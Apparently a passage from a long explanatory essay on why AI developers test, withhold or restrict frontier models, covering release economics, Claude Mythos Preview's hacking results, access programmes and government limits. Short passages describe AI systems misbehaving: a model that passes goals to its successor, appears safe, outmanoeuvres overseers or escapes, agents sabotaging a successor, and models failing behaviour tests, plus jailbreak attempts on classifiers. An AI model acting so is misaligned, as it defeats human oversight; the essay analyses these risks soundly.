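| **In testing** | GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. OpenAI announced the delay and said it would release the model. | GPT-4 in late 2022. OpenAI was preparing a release but had not announced the model. |
| **Withheld** | Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic announced it but gave it only to selected organisations. | The first Claude in 2022. Anthropic publicly explained its decision in 2023. |

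The secret column can include only models that later came to light, so we can't tell from it how many others there are. A company may hide a model it intends to sell, for example to surprise its rivals, or announce one it has no plans to sell, to impress investors or warn a government. Disclosure at least lets outsiders ask what would lead to a release.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a company finishes testing a model on 1 March and finds nothing wrong. It has enough chips to serve customers, but it waits until 1 May, when a rival launches a new model, so it can respond with a better model. All four conditions hold, and the company withheld the model for two months. The counterfactual question is easy to answer because the model had passed every test.

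Many businesses time their launches, and a two-month delay may do little harm. If the company needed those weeks to install servers or write instructions for customers, it would not be withholding anything. The delay would matter more if employees were using the model throughout to build its successor.

A second company plans a month of testing, then extends it month by month for a year. Each time, it says it will release the model once the tests are finished. This could be sincere. OpenAI, for example, had good reason to write new tests after its long-running model misbehaved. But a company could also keep adding tests to avoid admitting that it had decided to keep the model to itself.

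In that case, it helps to check whether the model has passed all the tests planned at the start. If it has, each extension needs a reason, such as a new kind of failure or an attack that got past the safeguards. Extensions without such a reason suggest withholding, especially if nobody is working on the launch. The company may start withholding the model without a clear change of policy, because managers could agree to each extension in good faith while becoming steadily more comfortable with having the model to themselves. The company would then be testing the model and withholding it at the same time.

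A third company builds a very large model solely to produce training data. The model works, but its answers are slow and expensive, and the company has never planned to sell it. The company trains a smaller model on the large model's outputs and releases the smaller one. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to do this because selling the large model would be uneconomical and would let competitors distil it.

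If the small model can do nearly everything the large one can, the company has kept back the large model's weights but very little capability. If the small model is much weaker, the company has capabilities that the public lacks. Even then, the company may never have considered releasing the large model. In that case, calling it "withheld" would be like saying a car maker withholds the machines in its factory. The model isn't in routine pre-release testing either, because no release is planned.

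### Internal deployment without intended release

Testing and withholding can therefore overlap, and some models fit neither description. Models that a company uses for its own work and has never intended to release need a third category. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may release an internal model later or use it only internally for its entire lifetime. Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used for coding and generating data according to Axios, belongs in this category.

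*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses different definitions. It defines an internally deployed model by the important work it does, such as AI research or producing training data, whether or not customers can also use it. It calls models that only the developer can use "unreleased models". Counting public models as internally deployed is sensible for studying safety, since they can also damage a company's systems if employees give them too much freedom. But the developer's release plans matter more for deciding whether the public is going without a capability.

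Those plans can change. A company may turn an experiment into a product, as Anthropic eventually did with Claude, or discover that a model it built to generate data would sell well. If the company then keeps the model back to protect its lead, the case no longer belongs in the third category and counts as withholding.

A company could also avoid the charge of withholding by never intending to release anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, says it will make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will very probably keep all its earlier systems to itself. It has at least been open about its plan from the beginning. It would be different if Anthropic or OpenAI, which have regularly sold frontier models, adopted the internal-only policy that Mills says people there are debating. If the company could have released its new models and would once have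 done so, the policy itself would be a decision to withhold them, even if each model was meant for employees from the start and no launch was cancelled.

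## Would competition stop a company from holding back?

The internal-only policy that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating would mean giving up sales. Sceptics doubt that a company with strong rivals could afford this for long. They reason roughly as follows:

1. A better model earns more than the one it replaces.
2. Rivals are close behind and will soon release something as good.
3. A company that delays a release therefore loses revenue at once, and may lose customers for good.
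4. No company would accept those losses without a strong reason, so a model that stays unreleased is nearly always unfinished.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration who later joined OpenAI, set out much of this argument in June 2026 while objecting to government limits on new models (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said developers spend enormous sums training a frontier model and recoup a significant part of the money in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay leaves a developer less time to earn back what it spent.

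Two months earlier, after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Ball had also given reasons to expect the opposite. He wrote that the best models might no longer be public in the way people were used to. iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a summary of a Bloomberg article, lists his reasons as limited computing power, economics, competitive advantage and safety.

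### Why a model might be worth more inside

Some writers think a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer than what customers would pay for it. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that the leading companies would earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence than by selling a bit more of today's AI. He adds that a release takes a lot of work, because staff have to build classifiers and user interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, which the company's own researchers don't need.

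Anthropic's share prospectus suggests that the company highly values using AI to build better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi interprets "closing the loop" in this way as its core business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The prospectus may exaggerate how well this will work, since it is meant to interest investors.

A company can run some copies of a model for its researchers and others for its customers. Faster research is therefore a reason to withhold the model only if releasing it would reduce the benefit to the company. Customers might use chips that the researchers need. Rivals might distil the model or use it for their own research. They might also learn from the release what is possible, and therefore where to invest.

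*Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes how a rival could benefit without copying anything. Suppose OpenAI releases a future GPT-8 that is good at AI research. A competitor could pay to use it to build GPT-9, taking the lead without having spent anything on developing GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks whether OpenAI could legally or technically prevent this.

### When delay pays

A simple rule can combine the two arguments. A company gains from delaying a release by another month if

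*e > p + q × s*

Here *e* is the monthly value of exclusivity, meaning what the company would lose by releasing the model. It includes research lost because customers are using the chips and any part of the company's lead that rivals would close. It doesn't include the benefit of using the model internally, which the company would have either way. The profit lost by not selling the model for a month is *p*. The chance that a rival releases a matching model during that month is *q*, and *s* is the loss if this happens while the company is still waiting, mostly from customers who switch.

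The numbers below are invented. In the starting case, *q × s* is 0.15 × $2 billion, or $300 million, and the lost profit is another $300 million. Exclusivity must therefore be worth more than $600 million a month for holding back to be profitable.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | *s* | *e* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $300 million | 0.15 | $2 billion | $600 million |
| Rivals fall behind | $300 million | 0.05 | $2 billion | $400 million |
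| Rivals draw level | $300 million | 0.40 | $2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Chips run short | $50 million | 0.15 | $2 billion | $350 million |
| Rivals fall behind and chips run short | $50 million | 0.05 | $2 billion | $150 million |

A shortage of chips lowers *p* because the company can serve the new model only by selling less of its old ones. It also raises *e* because researchers can't use the chips that serve customers. Exclusivity is worth less if a rival has nearly the same model, since the company has little advantage left to protect.

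Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which is about $600 million a month in operating profit. In the starting case, exclusivity would have to be worth as much as the whole company's current operating profit. Nobody outside these companies can measure *e*. The best hint so far is Sottiaux's remark that GPT-6 Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, but he gave no dollar figure.

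### How much a new model earns

Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Most of this comes from customers who pay based on how much they use the models. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* points out that many of these customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

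More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive (The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). If Anthropic had released nothing for six months, it would probably have lost less than 80% of its revenue, because many customers would have kept paying for the older models.

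Anthropic's quarterly figures also count against the idea that competition would stop a company from holding back. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026, though it kept its strongest model, Mythos Preview, from the general public for most of that quarter. Growth fell to 45% in the third quarter. Zvi blames this partly on Anthropic's models comparing less well with OpenAI's than before, but he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip and customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable. A company seems to need something better than its rivals sell, which may be well short of its best model.

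Competition can even make delay cheaper, because it lowers prices and therefore *p*. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, while the Chinese firm Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the cost of Claude Opus 5.5. MTS Live's *Moonshot's Red Queen* describes an investor's argument that an earlier Kimi model would push OpenAI and Anthropic towards selling at cost, but treats the more extreme predictions as an overreaction. Customers still pay more for quality. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of text traffic in August, but nearly two-thirds of spending went to Anthropic.

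Anthropic could probably survive a few months of lost profit. By Zvi's count, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A longer delay would be harder because Anthropic has to pay for much of its contracted computing power whether or not customers use it.

Managers may also accept a loss that the rule advises against. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company gave up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic does this only sometimes. When reporters asked in November about its unreleased models, a spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" (IBTimes UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). But some employees fear that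 executives will put profits before safety (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*).

### How close the rivals are

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the top US developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, reports these figures. Yeni Şafak cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a rival took four months on average to match a new model, *q* would be about 0.25, and *e* in the starting case would have to exceed $800 million.

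The gap may not stay this small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a shortage of chips pushes developers to find efficient methods and take technical risks that a richer company might avoid. But richer companies can run more experiments, and some inventions help more in larger training runs. If those advantages outweigh the effects of scarcity, the leader could delay a release for longer with little risk that a competitor would match it.

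But *q* depends on what rivals release, and they may be withholding models too. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept their best models internal, each would have less to lose by waiting. There are some signs of this. OpenAI says that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The second claim needs caution, because Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a detailed account of the same essay that Freedom Bunker covers, mentions a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model but no pause in releases. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one company releasing models like this would be enough to put pressure on the rest.

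A government can also lead a developer to hold back a finished model that it would prefer to release. When OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was the best way to reach a wide release quickly, according to The Information. His explanation fits the sceptics' view that OpenAI wanted to sell the model.

### Whether customers take chips from researchers

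The Bloomberg article that iPress summarises suggested that Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos to ration computing power, because the model was large and expensive to run. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was a cover story for a lack of chips. Neither article shows that a shortage of computing power led to the restriction, but Anthropic's prospectus lists failing to secure enough of it among the company's major risks.

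Large technology companies do make choices of this kind. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes how Microsoft could have rented more computing power to customers of Azure, its cloud service, but gave priority to its own workloads because they had higher margins and more long-term value. The trade-off may be less direct from day to day. When a guest told ChinaTalk in 2025 that research and deployment compete for computing power, a reader objected that research teams get a budget in advance and always have enough experiments waiting to use all of it. If so, research and deployment compete when managers set the budgets.

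Over a longer period, selling a model can pay for more research than it displaces. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, estimates that computing power costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving its models. The company can spend the difference on training if it can buy more chips, but developers often have to book capacity years ahead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, so money is less of an obstacle than it was.

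A shortage of chips thus explains a delay of some months better than a permanent one. Anthropic expected its agreements with SpaceX's AI business to reach full capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month, in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)). If Anthropic has plenty of chips after that and still doesn't release a finished model, a shortage will be a less convincing explanation.

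### Distillation and other leaks

US developers worry about distillation enough to cooperate against it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sharing information on how to stop Chinese developers from copying their models this way. Willison notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". These companies have a commercial interest in complaining, and their complaints don't show how much rivals gain from copying. Fast Company Middle East mentions that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, an Opus-like model, within a week of a new Opus, but says that nothing suggests GLM-5 used the new Opus. Rivals can also catch up by doing their own research.

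How rivals catch up matters for Ball's argument about the few profitable months after release. If they progress independently, a company that waits has fewer months to sell its model at a high price. But if they need to use or copy the released model to match it, waiting delays them too, and the company may lose much less.

A company can also try to protect its lead while selling the model, for example with restrictions like Fable's on AI research. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* found that Fable refused anything involving pretraining, even on toy models. Another had used about two million tokens on similar work without trouble. If such filters worked well, they would reduce *e* and weaken the case for withholding the whole model.

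Withholding a model does little to hide what is possible if the company publicizes the model's results. OpenAI announced its result on the unit distance conjecture before releasing the model that found it, which showed rivals that such a model was possible. They still couldn't examine its outputs or use it for their own research. A company mainly concerned with concealing its progress would probably have kept quiet about the result.

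### Selling less than the best

Both arguments so far treat release as a yes-or-no decision, but a company can sell one thing and use another. *Model access for third-parties* lists five ways for outsiders to end up with less than a developer's own staff, starting with the one its author expects to be most severe:

- The company never releases its best models, or gives them only to partners such as the military.
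- It releases them months after its staff start using them.
- It adds safeguards that restrict customers but not employees.
- It charges too much, or limits use too tightly, for outsiders to do as much work with the model.
- It lets employees fine-tune the model for their own tasks and doesn't offer this to others.

Competition pushes a company to match its rivals more than to release its strongest model. Customers can easily see when a rival's model is better or cheaper, but they can't see that the company's own employees have a stronger version, so they have no particular reason to leave because of it.

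The essay's author thought it plausible, at perhaps 10%, that Mythos-level models would be the last generation that almost anyone could buy. A very surprised commenter asked how companies would keep revenue growing exponentially without better products. The author answered that businesses were still adopting AI and might go on buying more of the same models, while private demonstrations could satisfy investors. Another commenter suggested that companies could keep improving smaller models through fine-tuning and distillation without ever selling the largest one. The replies to Whitfill's post include a similar idea, that companies could use their best general model internally and sell weaker general models, narrow specialist models or finished products made with AI.

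This weakens the last step of the sceptics' argument. Competition may force a company to release a good model every few months but still let it keep a better one to itself. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 while the company went on selling Claude, which shows that a company can do both.

### The dispute over consequences

People who agree about the incentives still disagree about whether delaying public deployment is good for the public. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from AI Futures Notes, advises against delay unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

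The author imagines a company that uses an AI to automate research and build a more capable successor. If the first AI has goals that nobody wants, or serves a small group of people, it can pass those goals on. Testing the successor just before its public release may then be too late, because it could appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to stop it, or escape. Releasing the earlier model publicly would have given outsiders a chance to notice problems and governments a chance to react, and would have spread the benefits beyond one company. The author thinks giving access only to selected partners misses most of these advantages.

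A delay of the same length could matter more as progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties* uses projections of how much AI will speed up software research. For June 2028, the projected speed-up is 2.8 times with the best internal models and about 2 times with those available three months earlier. For May 2029, the figures are 1,700 and 84, so outsiders three months behind would work at about a twentieth of the insiders' speed. These are forecasts, and according to the essay they probably exaggerate the gap, because most outsiders would be doing other kinds of work.

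However, a released model can help criminals, and it can help rivals build the next one. AI Futures Notes concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, especially for the first models that could help cause a catastrophe, but argues that gradual release helps defenders prepare in the longer term. It considers faster AI research by rivals plausibly the biggest downside of release. It still tentatively favours release, and argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training. Someone who puts more weight on biological weapons, where defence is harder, could accept most of the argument and reach the opposite conclusion.

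Dwarkesh Patel makes a related case against companies that call a model too dangerous for the public but let it build its successor. If their monitoring can't catch a customer making a bioweapon, he argues, it can't be trusted to catch AI agents sabotaging the next model. He has a point about the monitoring, but he goes too far in claiming that the problems of public release are a subset of those a company must solve for internal use. A public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of them malicious, while a company can choose the employees who use its model internally.

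Amodei wants the law to make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News, with an exception for safety and security research. Patel would also require that the public have the model for at least 90 days first, though possibly in a version with safeguards, as with Fable and Mythos. That would reverse the incentive described above, because a company that can now withhold a model and still use it to build the next one would have to release it first.

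## Models restricted on security grounds

OpenAI was the first prominent developer to hold back a language model for fear of misuse. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any piece of text, but published only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam.

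The smallest version had 124 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Between releases, it worked with outside researchers and watched how people used the smaller versions.

The findings OpenAI published with the full GPT-2 model were mixed. Readers in a survey by Cornell University researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the previous version. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. But the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the versions it had already released. Withholding the full model would also have protected less by then, because two researchers at Brown University had published their own copy of it in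 August.

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, still treats the episode as the start of a routine in which companies advertise their models by calling them dangerous. The fear turned out to be exaggerated, but OpenAI could not have known that in February 2019. It used its experience with each version to decide when to release the next, so the release of GPT-2 is closer to routine testing than to strategic withholding, even though OpenAI was mainly testing how the public would behave.

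### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic had a more specific reason for caution. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi contrasts OpenAI's general unease about that model with the danger of giving anyone with a credit card the means to attack nearly all the world's software.

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely. The company had never held such a review before. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card.

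The public found out about the model by accident on 26 March. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that human error and a badly configured website system had exposed a draft blog post. The draft warned that coming models would exploit security flaws much faster than defenders could respond. This shows that Anthropic had settled on a security explanation before the public asked why it couldn't use the model. But the draft was publicity material, so it is weaker evidence of the company's motives than an internal memo would be.

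Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its hacking capabilities. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction; Anthropic's managers decided on it separately. Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if the model were generally available.

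### What the model could do

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of them within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

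Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that 1,000 runs searching OpenBSD for bugs cost only about $20,000 in computing and found several. The model could also combine flaws that were harmless on their own. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it chained several together to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

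In tests on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic tested only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so none of these attacks would have taken over a user's computer. Most of the successes also relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, has since fixed. Without those bugs, Mythos Preview generally got only part of the way to a working attack.

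Outsiders could not check the total at first, because about 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes of many of its reports. These are short codes calculated from the documents, and they let the company prove later that it had written the reports by April. Mozilla provided better evidence two weeks after the announcement, when it said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

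### Who received access

Anthropic gave the model to a group it called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and the total had reached about 200 by early June. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* points out that a few outside customers had been using the model through a research programme before the announcement.

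Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because participants spend them on Anthropic's own product, and they might win it customers. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

The terms allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, but Anthropic's own staff had no such limit. A bank in the programme could use the model to scan its software for flaws but not to write a new payments system, while Anthropic could use it to help build the next Claude.

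The programme was meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers got a similar model, but repairs have been slow. Patrick Garrity, a security researcher, estimated in September that less than 1% of the flaws had been fixed, largely because people have to check each report and write each repair. If Anthropic had waited for the repairs, the public would probably still not have a model of this class.

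### Would Anthropic have released it?

By 7 April Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview thoroughly enough to publish more than 200 pages of results. It called the model the best-aligned it had ever trained, meaning the one whose behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Better results on the same tests would not have led to a release.

Anthropic said it needed better safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs, and that it would try out new ones on an upcoming Opus model, which was less dangerous. This was a loose release condition because Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work.

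Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class with added safeguards that it said were robust enough for the general public. Separate classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In over 1,000 hours of attempts, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test.

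Dianne Na Penn of Anthropic told Fortune that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first, and that the company wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could. Accepting this flaw to launch sooner suggests that Anthropic wanted to sell the model.

The answer to the counterfactual question therefore differs for the model, its general abilities and its hacking skills. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview itself, and it has never made one, so it withheld that model. It was willing to sell the same level of general ability once its classifiers worked, so the nine-week wait for Fable 5 was closer to routine testing. Anthropic still reserves the unrestricted hacking skills for approved users, and would do so even if the model itself got a perfect score in testing.

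### The charge of publicity

When Fable 5 launched in June, Marcus accused Anthropic of having played the media "like a fiddle" and then simply added some guardrails. But Anthropic had already said in April that guardrails were what was missing, which makes his criticism less convincing.

Independent tests suggest that Anthropic did not invent the danger. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps.

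In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, so Anthropic had evidently kept training the model after announcing it. This version finished the simulation in six of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also solved a second simulation, which no earlier model had solved, in three of 10 attempts.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. They do not show that it could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated networks had no security staff trying to stop it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* also warns against reading too much into the three successes.

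Sceptics have a better argument based on other companies' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their view that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that by late June, two evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity. Anthropic may therefore have overestimated how much harm a general release would do, or how long its restriction would keep such skills away from attackers. But such a mistake would not make Anthropic insincere, and it had to decide before anyone had seen the effects of GPT-5.5's release.

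Publicity is also a poor explanation for a restriction that continues in November, when Mythos is no longer new and other companies restrict the same skills.

### The charge of too little computing power

Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI gave investors a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to train and serve so large a model. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those investors' money and could not inspect Anthropic's chips, so its claim is weak evidence.

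Mythos Preview cost participants two and a half times as much as Fable 5 cost the public, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Outsiders can't work out the actual cost because, as *Behold Mythos!* notes, Anthropic has not disclosed the size of either model. Computing power was still tight in June. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for two weeks, planned to charge separately for it after that, and said it would return the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity.

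A company that is short of chips can charge more or limit how much each customer uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It doesn't need to limit partners to using the model for cybersecurity. And since June, Anthropic has sold Fable to the public while restricting Mythos, although the two have the same weights and should cost about the same to run.

A shortage could well explain why Anthropic waited for a cheaper successor instead of adding classifiers to Mythos Preview and selling it. If the shortage was that severe, "withheld" is too strong a word for the older model. But it can't explain why the public can buy access to a model and still not be able to use its hacking capabilities.

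### Public models with restricted abilities

Since June, companies have mostly restricted particular abilities and put the rest of the model on general sale. In a restricted subject, the model on general sale can be far less capable than the restricted one. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, while the company described Mythos 5 as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. The testers did not try to get around the classifiers, so a determined attacker might have made some progress.

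Anthropic has since handled biology and hacking differently. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including many from ordinary researchers, and Anthropic said it hoped to narrow this restriction soon. After further testing, it updated the biology safeguards to block far fewer harmless requests, so the extra blocking was a fault in an unfinished safeguard.

Anthropic has set up a lasting application process for using its models for hacking. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The programme also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, cheaper models that anyone can buy. Anthropic probably expects to check its users' credentials for years, since it would be unlikely to build three levels of access for a restriction it expected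 to lift within weeks.

Anthropic says it uses the distillation classifier to stop developers in authoritarian countries from copying Fable 5 and releasing the result without safeguards. The classifier also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell from a blocked request which reason mattered more.

OpenAI divides GPT-6 Astra in much the same way. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said at launch that only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a separate "GPT-6 Cyber" in a table of test results. It scored 61% on a hacking benchmark and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two companies' models were given different tasks, so the scores are not a fair comparison. This restriction is unrelated to OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed tests of its own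 behaviour.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon combined a short wait for testing with a longer restriction. Google's announcement of 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". At first only members of Google's Fairwind Program could use it. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes these members as governments and trusted partners who need Google's strongest cybersecurity models.

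Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google spent the restricted period on the further safety tests it had promised and opened the model to developers and paying subscribers on 13 October. Nobody outside Google knows whether bad results could have stopped the launch.

Google also used Argon itself during the wait. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports Google's claim that the model increased the amount of code its teams submitted through AI agents by more than 35%. Approved security specialists still get a version with looser limits through Fairwind. Google plans to admit hundreds more partners to the programme, according to The News' *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*, but it has not offered that version to the public.

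### Restrictions that came from the government

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, directing several agencies to set up a testing protocol that companies could choose to follow before releasing a model. The order came weeks late because officials disagreed about how strict and how compulsory the tests should be, according to Axios.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national, wherever they lived. The department reportedly relied on export controls, which let a government keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

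On 26 June the department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Four days later Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the restrictions, and both models were available again on 1 July.

Without the government's order, Anthropic would clearly have kept Fable 5 on sale. If the order was legally binding, the government withheld the models from foreigners. Americans lost access because of how Anthropic complied. Someone who looked only at which models were available in late June would have seen a finished model that nobody could buy, and might have blamed the company.

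OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because the government only asked for a restricted release. The White House made the request in late June, while Anthropic's models were still suspended. Axios says this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Its unnamed source said the White House made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

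OpenAI had just seen Anthropic's suspension, which would make a polite request hard to refuse. But the same source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the suspension. Altman told staff that he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later and did not want such arrangements to become permanent.

If the government's tests could have ended the restriction, OpenAI was waiting for a test result, as in routine testing, except that the government decided whether the model passed. But the testing framework was unfinished, so GPT-5.6 had no published standard to meet. A company in that position can't tell its customers what would lead to a release, even if it wants to. Several investors and executives complained to Axios about this and asked for clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected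 to the restrictions themselves and warned that they would undermine the US in its race with China.

### Who can use the models now

By late November 2026, the public could buy nearly all of these models or their successors. The remaining restrictions mostly concern hacking and, in Anthropic's case, biology.

| Model | Access in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone can download the full model, as they have been able to since November 2019. |
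| Claude Mythos Preview | It never had a general release. Anthropic offered its users an upgrade to Mythos 5 in June. |
| Claude Fable 5 | Its successor, Fable 5.2, is on sale to subscribers and developers. It passes many questions about hacking and biology to weaker models. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Security teams can apply to use its successor, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has a separate application process for life scientists who need fewer restrictions. |
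| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI has since replaced it as its flagship with GPT-6 Astra. |
| GPT-6 Astra | It is on general sale, and version 6.2 followed in November. OpenAI limits the full cyber abilities to selected users. |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Developers and paying subscribers can use it. Google gives a version with looser cyber limits to approved specialists. |

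## Models kept for the company's own use

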